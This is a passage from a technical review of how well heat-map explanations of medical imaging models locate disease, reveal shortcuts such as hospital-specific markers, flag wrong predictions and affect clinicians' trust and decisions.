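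Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test films to provide the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark, since even experts don't draw identical outlines.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the combinations, but its overlap, averaged over the ten findings, was still 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower.

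The maps' failure to locate support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is more surprising. The model detected these devices with an AUC of 0.97, yet the map's hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of films, and the average IoU was 0.16. So a model can detect a finding very well even when its map locates it poorly. Saporta and colleagues found that localization was worse for small findings and for long or irregular ones. A tube is both thin and long, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't trace it. When a film contained several separate areas of disease, the map often merged them into one.

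The map overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was more than twice theirs. This advantage probably comes more from the outlines than from the map. Qiu later found that the benchmark group's regions had a median of 68% of the area of the reference regions. A large, soft heat map can match a generous outline better than another radiologist's tight outline does. The map didn't significantly beat the radiologists on any finding when scored by hit rate, which depends less on outline size.

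Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped the disease better when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model makes a confident positive prediction. I would be cautious about that, because the analysis included films where the model missed the finding, which left no highlighted region to score. Those films combine a low probability with zero overlap, which produces a positive correlation even if confidence is unrelated to where the map falls. When the team used hits instead of overlap and included only correctly detected cases, the relation with confidence held for only four of the ten findings.

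Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the results as a reason to refine heat maps before clinicians rely on them. Later work has found a similar gap. On CheXpert, Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models that learn to match images with text, which also located large, well-defined findings reasonably well but did much worse on small or diffuse ones.

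The same problem can occur with newer vision-language models. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) shows examples from four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma. For a small metal or other foreign object, the maps of all four partly spread over the whole chest. In another example, all four answered correctly, although their maps matched the experts' region to very different degrees.

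### Turning a heat map into a box

Many public datasets mark disease with boxes instead of outlines, so a tester has to turn the heat map into a box too. How the tester does this can change the result more than the choice of map does. Qiu showed this in October 2026 with 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on 880 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet.

The usual threshold keeps every pixel above half of the map's range. With class activation mapping (CAM), this gave boxes a median of 5.9 times as large as the radiologists' boxes. A box that large can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, even if it contains the whole lesion. Raising the threshold on the same maps to 70% of the range shrank the boxes to 2.1 times the radiologists' area. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%.

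Some papers divide the shared area by the area of the predicted box instead of the area of the union, which unfairly favors tiny boxes. If a map highlights 4 by 4 pixels inside the 20 by 20 lesion, this measure gives a perfect 1, while the IoU is 0.04.

The software also needs a rule for maps with several hot areas. It can draw the box around the largest area, the area with the hottest pixel, or all of them. CAM and Grad-CAM maps usually have one hot area, so the choice of rule changed their scores by 0.02 or less. But Qiu's own map, which multiplies a CAM by a map of unusual-looking patches, tends to have several. It located 64% of the boxes with the largest-area rule and 42% with the hottest-pixel rule. With either of the alternatives to the largest-area rule, it scored lower than both CAM and Grad-CAM, so its apparent superiority depends on a setting that many papers don't state.

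### Scoring without looking at the patient

A high localization score means little unless the finding's location varies between images. The heart lies in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a program could score very well on enlarged hearts by always marking the middle of the image, without reading the pixels. A position baseline measures how well a method can score using location alone.

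Qiu's version keeps the size of the box that each map produced and changes only its position. The controls shift the box, put it in a random place, or fix it at the centre of the film, and the map has to beat the best control for each finding. The table gives the results for a DenseNet-121, where a finding counts as located if the IoU is at least 0.1.

| Map | Average score over eight findings | Best position control | Findings where the map clearly beats the control |
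|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.48 | 0.37 | 2 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.36 | 4 of 7 |
| Qiu's product map | 0.60 | 0.32 | 6 of 7 |

A box placed without regard to the film's contents thus scores about three quarters as high as CAM. The last column leaves out enlarged hearts because a control box of CAM's size located every one of them on the measure that divides by the predicted box's area. The counts are a better guide than the gaps between the scores, because a smaller box is harder to place correctly by luck and so is compared with a weaker control.

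By contrast, Grad-CAM located only 13% of nodules on the same measure. But the map and its control gave different results for seven to ten nodules, depending on the training run, and the map was right in all of those cases. The score alone, whether low or perfect, therefore doesn't show whether a map contains information about the patient.

On the CheXlocalize films, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 and its position control 0.606, so moving the box elsewhere did not lower the score. To check whether the test was too hard, Qiu treated the benchmark radiologists as another kind of map. They beat their own control on seven of eight findings, while CAM beat its control on three.

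That comparison somewhat favors the radiologists because it includes only findings that both groups had marked. When Qiu swapped the groups and scored the reference radiologists against the benchmark ones, the count fell from seven to four. Radiologists can clearly pass the test, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

Models that answer in text seem to rely on position too. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar et al., 2026) tested how well several of them could locate findings on chest X-rays. GPT-4, now an old model, did well on findings with a fixed anatomical location but struggled with those whose location varies from patient to patient.

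### An audit with anatomical templates

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad applied a similar idea to four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. According to The New Indian Express, Parameswari Krishnamurthy led the study, which was accepted at MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing. The team compared the models' heat maps with regions that radiologists had marked in three public datasets and in another group of patients with pneumothorax.

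MAIRA-2 matched the radiologists' regions best, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. The team also made simple anatomical templates by averaging the usual locations of findings. A Russian news article, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), reports that the models were no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. On atypical cases, where the finding differed markedly from the average, the locations MAIRA-2 and MedGemma marked did depend on the individual film.

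The result on typical cases doesn't show that a model often highlights the place where a disease is common instead of the place where it is, although the article interprets it that way. Suppose a model uses every film properly but its map always lands 3 cm from the centre of the disease. The template might be closer than the map in a typical patient, at only 1 cm off, and further away in an atypical one, at 8 cm off, even though the model used the film equally in both. A template is almost unbeatable on cases selected for resembling it, so the atypical cases are the ones that test whether a map falls on the disease, and only two of the four models are reported to have passed that test.

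The team also found that localization got worse when they removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. A model that used a fixed template for each diagnosis would also get worse, because knowing that the diagnosis is "enlarged heart" is enough to know roughly where to point. But a radiologist would also do worse if nobody said which of several findings to mark, so this result alone can't show whether the models place the map out of habit or search the image for the finding.

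Two radiologists then judged heat maps for 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of the ranking by overlap. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful in practice, because a radiologist also examines the tissue around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends. Press accounts give these rankings without the scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

### Better-placed maps that explain the model less

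Even a map that beats every position baseline may not explain the classifier. One ingredient of the product map in Qiu's experiment is a separate network's map of unusual patches, which uses nothing from the classifier and is identical for every finding. On its own, this map still located disease reasonably well, averaging 0.50 on the test in the table, between CAM's 0.48 and Grad-CAM's 0.53. Two other networks used in the same way did much worse (0.32 and 0.14), and the study was too small to establish that the best one is equal to CAM.

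Qiu then made occlusion maps of the classifier, covering each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image mean, and compared them with the three maps in the table. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for the product map, the reverse of their order on localization. The correlations ranked the maps in the same order for two other network designs and on the CheXlocalize films.

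This evidence is limited because all three correlations are low, a flat fill can itself disturb the model, and a deletion test ranked the maps differently for different networks. Qiu's advice still seems right: someone who wants to know why the model predicted a finding should read the CAM, and someone who wants a rough location can use the product map.

The same divergence can appear when developers train the model itself to produce better-placed maps. Akter and colleagues did this with their consistency objective, and the share of the map's total inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41.

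Their results for separate tumour types are odder still. Before the extra training, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 25% of slices with a glioma and only 7% of slices with a pituitary tumour. The pituitary maps were the worst placed, yet they looked by far the most faithful on the deletion score, where lower is better, at 0.07 against 0.39 for gliomas. On the insertion score, where higher is better, they looked the least faithful, at 0.43 against 0.81 for gliomas.

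I suspect the network rarely classifies any altered slice as "pituitary tumour". That would lower both scores regardless of the map, and removing parts of the slice in random order would show whether this happens.

Training a model on where experts look doesn't guarantee better-placed maps either. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained partly on the coordinates of radiologists' visual attention. On 300 new chest X-rays, the average adjusted correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention was −0.004, compared with 0.083 without those coordinates in training, so the maps were almost unrelated to the radiologists' attention in either case.

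### What to report with a localization score

A single average over all findings hides most of what a reader needs. Here are invented results for 100 films with an enlarged heart and 100 with a nodule:

| Finding | Hit rate | Position template | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Nodule | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The template always marks the place where the finding is most common. The tester has to build it from other patients' outlines, separately for each finding, and fix it before scoring any test film. For the shuffled control, the tester scores each patient's map against the outline of another patient with the same finding. This keeps the map's usual position and shape and breaks only its link with the patient. Scrambling the pixels within a map is a much weaker control, because almost any smooth blob over the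 chest will score higher than scattered dots.

In this example, the map is useless for locating enlarged hearts and quite informative about nodules, even though its hit rate for nodules is much lower. Controls can also show that a map is uninformative. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that their vision-language models' attention maps never overlapped the true region more than shifted or random controls did.

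The report should name the measure and, for overlap, also give the threshold, the rule for drawing boxes and the typical size of the highlighted region compared with the experts' region. It should state whether films on which the model missed the disease count as failures or are excluded, because excluding them can make a model that often misses the disease appear to locate it well. It should also give the number of films for each finding. With 100 nodules and a hit rate of 0.34, the standard error is about 0.05, so another map that scores 0.40 on a different hundred may be no better.

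## Using maps to look for shortcuts and wrong predictions

Developers use sensitivity maps to look for faults in the model as a whole, such as a shortcut that affects thousands of predictions, while clinicians use them to check whether one patient's prediction is wrong. A method that works for developers can still be useless to clinicians.

### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana, and trained models of the same kind as CheXNet. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on films from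 Indiana.

The pneumonia rate in films from the two training hospitals was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using the images, reached an AUC of 0.861. It scored this high because about 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the films without it came from NIH. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares.

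To exploit this, a network has to recognise the hospital from the film. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. In their heat maps of this network, the hottest area on some films was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

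The maps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show that a film contains clues to its origin but not that the pneumonia model used them. Evidence that it did came when Zech and colleagues tested the joint model on each hospital separately. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as models trained on one hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Its much higher score on the mixed films must have come largely from telling the hospitals apart.

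They also trained models on five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH and Mount Sinai | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did at the two training hospitals, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two columns, however, is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

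A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department films from its inpatient films with 100% accuracy. The team later learned that the emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines and that the archive stored those films with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. They noticed this by looking through the films, without using a map.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined COVID-19 detectors in their 2021 paper *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Chapagai and colleagues cite it and work by Zech and colleagues as evidence that models learn shortcuts specific to a hospital or its equipment.

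Collections of COVID-19 scans made such shortcuts especially likely. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns that if scans with and without the disease come from different sources, systematic differences between the sources will very probably confound the results. It mentions a CT model whose accuracy fell from 88% to 56% on another dataset. If every positive scan came from one source and every negative scan from another, a model that recognised only the source would get a perfect score. A developer can discover this risk before making any map by listing where the scans came from. A map may then suggest which feature reveals the source, and a test set with both classes from the same hospital can confirm whether the model depends on it.

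### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

Zech and colleagues already suspected that the hospital mattered when they made their maps. A developer who suspects nothing is in a harder position. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated that position in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in training data made up of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one experiment, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty.

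They confirmed without using a map that the models had learned these shortcuts. They took images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the planted signal and counted how many switched to the class paired with that signal. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal was added.

They then compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

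| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged films, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged films, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against normal model, on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps mark a visible shortcut if the tester knows to use films that contain it. But the scores in the second row aren't much lower, so the maps also partly mark the tag when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). Part of this similarity may come from empty areas that the maps share. Even so, a developer who sees a coloured tag can't conclude that the model relies on it.

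The third row covers the case of a tester who doesn't know about the tag and examines films without it. The maps can't highlight the tag because it isn't in these films, so the tester would need to notice something odd about the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a tester. Their reasoning is convincing, but the numbers are harder to interpret. By their rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods gave quite different maps for the two models. But two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and a developer usually has no second model to compare.

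For the blurred background, all four methods did poorly even when the tester knew what to look for.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With no explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and also saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user specifies, such as "tag". The participants weren't clinicians, and a radiologist might be quicker to distrust a model whose map marks a hospital tag.

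Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the general conclusion. They argue that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, although new techniques are needed to make better use of that information. Both papers could be right, because a program that compares many maps may detect a difference that a person can't see in one map.

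### Why some shortcuts leave no hot spot

A heat map can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut occupies a small area that stands out from the rest. The network that recognised hospitals could do so from most parts of a film. Its last layer divided each film into 49 cells, and across 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 cells per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Its clues probably included differences in exposure, image processing or file compression, which affect every part of a film.

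The metal token became visible only because Zech and colleagues subtracted the average of all the cells before colouring the map. Suppose 48 cells each add 4 points of evidence for NIH and the cell with the token adds 6, for an average of 4.04. After the subtraction, the token's cell has 1.96 and each of the others has −0.04, so the map shows a single bright spot. But the token's cell supplies only 3% of the evidence. If removing the token lowered its cell to 4, the average would drop only from 4.04 to 4.00.

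An occlusion map of the same film would be almost blank, as it was for the film with two lesions, because whichever cell the patch covers, the model can still identify the hospital from the other 48. Rescaling the colours could then make a trivial difference between cells appear as a bright spot.

A shortcut can also lie inside the organ, where a hot spot looks correct. For example, Zech and colleagues note that many NIH films labelled as pneumothorax show a chest tube. A map that highlights the side of the chest could come from a model that recognises the collapsed lung or from one that recognises the tube. The difference matters in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a tube. A developer can tell the two models apart by measuring accuracy separately on pneumothorax films with and without tubes.

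### Changing the whole image

If a shortcut may be spread across the whole image, it makes sense to test for it by changing the whole image. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers did this with the colour shift that confirmed the pink tint as a shortcut. Other simple changes include rotating, cropping or zooming the image and adjusting its brightness or contrast.

These tests are especially informative for segmentation models, which draw the outline of an organ instead of returning one score. Write *T*_θ for a transformation of strength θ, such as a rotation by θ degrees, *m* for the model and *y* for the correct outline. The tester plots

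*D*(θ) = Dice(*m*(*T*_θ *x*), *T*_θ *y*)

where the Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The correct outline has to rotate with the image, but it stays the same if only the brightness changes.

A network for outlining the heart on MRI, trained on UK Biobank scans, did badly on a different collection until its users rotated the images by 90°, because the two file formats store the axes differently. It worked consistently on images about 120 to 320 pixels wide and failed completely below 100 or above 500. Another heart network, trained further on only 90 images, had partly learned where hearts usually are, and tended to mark the right-hand side of the picture even after a 180° rotation moved the heart to the left. A heat map of a normally oriented scan could easily have failed to show this, because the heart would have been in its usual place.

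Such a curve shows what the model depends on, but not whether it should depend on it. For example, a network that analyzes heart scans but fails on upside-down ones can still be used in a hospital that never produces upside-down scans.

The most drastic change to an image is to remove it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% correctly, more than two of the systems that received the X-ray (47.9% and 46.6%). It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100% there.

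Removing the image is a crude test, however, because the result depends on the model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three multimodal models that normally use the image output "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Every correct "no" they had given with the X-ray, 25% to 41% of their correct answers, therefore stayed correct without it.

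A better test is to swap in another patient's X-ray. The answer should stay the same if both patients have the same label for the finding in question, and change if their labels are opposite. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed. The last column comes from a separate test on 452 questions, in which a black rectangle covered the area radiologists had marked.

| System | X-ray with the same label | X-ray with the opposite label | Marked area hidden |
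|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 30% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 18% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% | 6% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often with either kind of swap, so they depended on the picture but not on the disease in it. The other four models clearly used the image, but they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

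Of the models tested, the image-only classifier changed its answers most often after an opposite-label swap and, except for LLaVA-Med, least often when the marked area was hidden. It may use evidence from the whole film, which a test of one region would miss. Alternatively, hiding the area may have lowered its score without taking it below the threshold, since Lotfinia and colleagues counted only answers that flipped. Recording the scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

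The hidden-area results also need a control. Covering the marked area changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers, but covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror position, changed 13.5%. Most of the changes therefore came from the black rectangle itself rather than from hiding the disease.

The swap test can't rule out shortcuts either, because two patients with opposite labels may also differ in their tubes, their age or the machine that took the film. The four systems that use the image changed their answers 23 to 42 percentage points more often after opposite-label swaps than after same-label swaps. This gap fell to between 16 and 34 points when Lotfinia and colleagues considered only swaps that kept the same direction of view. Part of the original gap could therefore have come from the view, although the questions in this subset were also different, which may explain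 some of the drop.

### Spotting one wrong prediction at a new hospital

A heat map is supposed to help a clinician who doubts a result by showing when the model responds to the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained on NIH films. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per model, each about one finding on one film. The films came from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

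They concentrated on flags, meaning findings that the model reported as present. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect. They summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

A program outlined the lungs and heart on each film to define the region. If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half the film, *E* is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. The maximum for that film is 2, and an even map has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the region's size is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently. The same 80% in a region covering two thirds of the film would give an *E* of 1.2.

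The competing measure was the model's own confidence, specifically how far the logit lay above the threshold for reporting the finding. To compare the two, Chapagai and colleagues calculated an AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also combined confidence with a second check, the agreement between the predictions for a film and its mirror image, and measured how much enrichment added to that combination. These are the results for the DenseNet:

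| Site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the vision transformer, the changes were between 0 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the study rules out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site, as long as developers fit the error detector at the training hospital.

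In Hanoi, adding the map made the detector clearly worse. At NIH, after adjusting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector rated them as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, this relation was reversed. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the cause isn't specific to Grad-CAM, but the relation did not reverse for the vision transformer.

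Much of the reversal probably reflects the mix of findings at each site. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have an *E* of 1.8 and flags for pneumonia always have 1.5. At the first hospital, 70% of the heart flags and 50% of the pneumonia flags are wrong, so a high *E* goes with errors. At the second, 40% of the heart flags and 70% of the pneumonia flags are wrong, so a high *E* goes with correct answers. But *E* is the same for every flag of a given finding, so it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within that finding. In the real data, too, the DenseNet's enrichment was close to chance at separating them for the typical finding at both sites (0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi).

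The DenseNet raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 56.6% were false. If a hospital kept only the more confident half, the false share would fall to 42.1%, or about 244 of 580 flags. If it instead kept the half with the highest enrichment, the share would fall only to 50.3%, or about 292 flags. Filtering by confidence is also unsatisfying, because it would discard about 168 of the 504 correct flags.

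It isn't surprising that the maps helped so little, because a confident false alarm arises when the network mistakes something in the chest for disease, and a faithful map then marks the chest. For the DenseNet, whose map adds up to the logit minus a constant, fewer than 3% of flags had an *E* below 1. The case the clinician imagined, a wrong answer with a map that colours the corner of the film, was rare.

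Enrichment also gives a map on the wrong lobe of the lung the same score as a map on the correct one, though a radiologist might notice the difference at once. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test readers, so their study doesn't show whether an expert could detect errors that the formula misses. NIH's labels also contain mistakes, so some of the flags counted as wrong there may have been correct.

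When the detector was refitted with labelled cases from the new site, enrichment did improve the detection of *missed* findings, by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons at Stanford and in Hanoi. Films with a missed finding tended to have more concentrated maps than films without the disease, probably because the evidence was present but too weak to cross the threshold. Refitting didn't help for flags.

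A hospital with a few hundred labelled films might do better to use them to reset the model's thresholds. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema), compared with 42.4% at NIH. The threshold was too high, which a heat map would not have shown. The model still ranked the films well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a lower threshold would have detected many of the missed cases.

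### Better-placed maps on polyps

*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) found that the position of the map was associated with accuracy in classifying bowel polyps. The study used 2,133 endoscopic images of 376 polyps from two Dutch hospitals, and a physician had outlined every polyp. Four algorithms classified each polyp as benign or premalignant, with a Grad-CAM map for each prediction.

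For all four algorithms, the diagnosis was correct more often when a larger share of the heat map lay on the polyp. The odds of a correct answer rose by 1.3% to 3.9%, depending on the algorithm, for each extra percentage point. For the algorithm with the smallest effect, which was right 79% of the time, 20 more percentage points on the polyp would correspond to an accuracy of about 83%. The share of the polyp that the map left uncovered was not consistently related to accuracy.

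This conflicts with the chest X-ray study less than it seems to. Thijssen and colleagues compared the map with the outline of the lesion, a much more precise target than the whole chest. This was possible because every image contained a polyp that the endoscopist could see, and the only question was its type. On a chest X-ray, the question is often whether there is a lesion at all, and in a false alarm there is no correct area for the map to highlight.

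The polyp study also does not describe comparing its maps with the algorithms' confidence. In Hanoi, enrichment was also informative on its own, with a score of 0.618, but it added no information beyond confidence. The polyp maps might likewise repeat information already in the algorithms' probabilities.

Another possible explanation is the mix of polyps. About 93% were premalignant, so an algorithm was usually right when it predicted "premalignant" and usually wrong when it predicted "benign". If maps for "premalignant" tend to lie on the polyp and maps for "benign" tend to spread over the surrounding bowel, well-placed maps will go with correct predictions even if their position adds no information about whether a particular prediction is correct. Comparing the maps for right and wrong predictions separately within each predicted class would test this.

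Thijssen and colleagues suggest that when the heat map falls mostly beside the polyp, the endoscopist could move the endoscope and take another picture. This is easy to do and may well help, since a blurred or badly aimed image could both displace the map and cause a wrong diagnosis. But they analysed existing images and didn't test repositioning. A trial could have endoscopists take a second picture after every poorly placed map and after a random sample of well-placed ones, then check whether accuracy improves more after the poorly placed maps.

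## Showing maps to clinicians: what they say and what they decide

A map can improve a patient's care only if it helps a clinician make a better decision. Some researchers show clinicians a map and ask for their opinion of it, while others give them cases to diagnose and count the correct answers. The findings often conflict, because clinicians tend to rate maps favourably even when the maps barely change their diagnoses.

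### What clinicians say

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of how health professionals evaluate explanations. Of these, 37 (72.5%) included heat maps or other methods that score parts of the input by importance. The table shows how many studies directly measured each outcome, across all types of explanation.

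| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer participants, and the reviewers rate only eight as having a low risk of bias. The row on decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations, because it counts an experiment on brain tumours, described below, in which most of the improvement came from the AI's answer and very little from the map. Ud Din and colleagues find that heat maps in the more rigorous studies improve clinicians' opinion of the AI but rarely improve their diagnoses.

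An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), found seven imaging studies that had measured trust. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, a survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results easier to understand were also more inclined to trust and use it. But physicians who like AI in general may give high ratings for both understanding and trust, so the survey doesn't establish that explanations create trust.

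Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output. The doctors often overestimated how well they understood an output.

Surgeons were less enthusiastic about saliency maps when they could compare them with other aids. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons who remove tumours of the pituitary gland, which lies close to vital arteries and nerves. Each surgeon saw the same still image from an operation, with AI outlines of the anatomy and one of five aids at a time. They rated each aid from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether it was useful and whether it showed how accurate the AI was.

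| Addition to the outlines | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons ranked the saliency map second last among the additions, ahead of the similar images. They didn't rank it significantly higher than the outlines with nothing added.

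One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that the colours highlighted the most obvious boundaries more than the nearby transitional areas, which are more dangerous to operate on. The first surgeon was right about a real limit, since sensitivity maps aren't designed to show certainty. The second comment is harder to interpret because Khan and colleagues had drawn the colours by hand in an image editor to look plausible. The survey therefore shows what surgeons think of the idea of a saliency map, but a computed map might have highlighted different areas.

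In a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues summarise, ten radiologists who read prostate MRI reported that they barely trusted the heat maps, found them hard to understand and saw no clinical use for them. Their main complaint was that the maps marked the wrong places. Seven radiologists in a 2023 study by Hamm and colleagues responded well to explanations that related the prediction to clinical features. The two studies used different designs, so their results can't be compared directly.

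Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations by example, including counterfactual images, more promising than heat maps. In the largest study behind that view, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual X-rays or one of two kinds of heat map. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding and more trust. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and a radiologist may notice flaws in a generated X-ray that a layperson would miss.

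### Trust that depends on being right

More trust in an AI is an improvement only if it is warranted. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. One display let them check individual lesions. Their confidence in the AI rose when the display matched their own reading and fell when it exposed an error. A questionnaire that averaged trust would count that fall as a failure, although a useful explanation should lower confidence when the AI is wrong.

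In dermatology, clinicians' trust in an AI seems to depend only weakly on whether its explanation agrees with their own reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested a system that names the features of a skin lesion that support its diagnosis. The clinicians had earlier listed the features they themselves considered important. Among 871 readings where the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, the rank correlation between trust and the overlap of their reasons was 0.087, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

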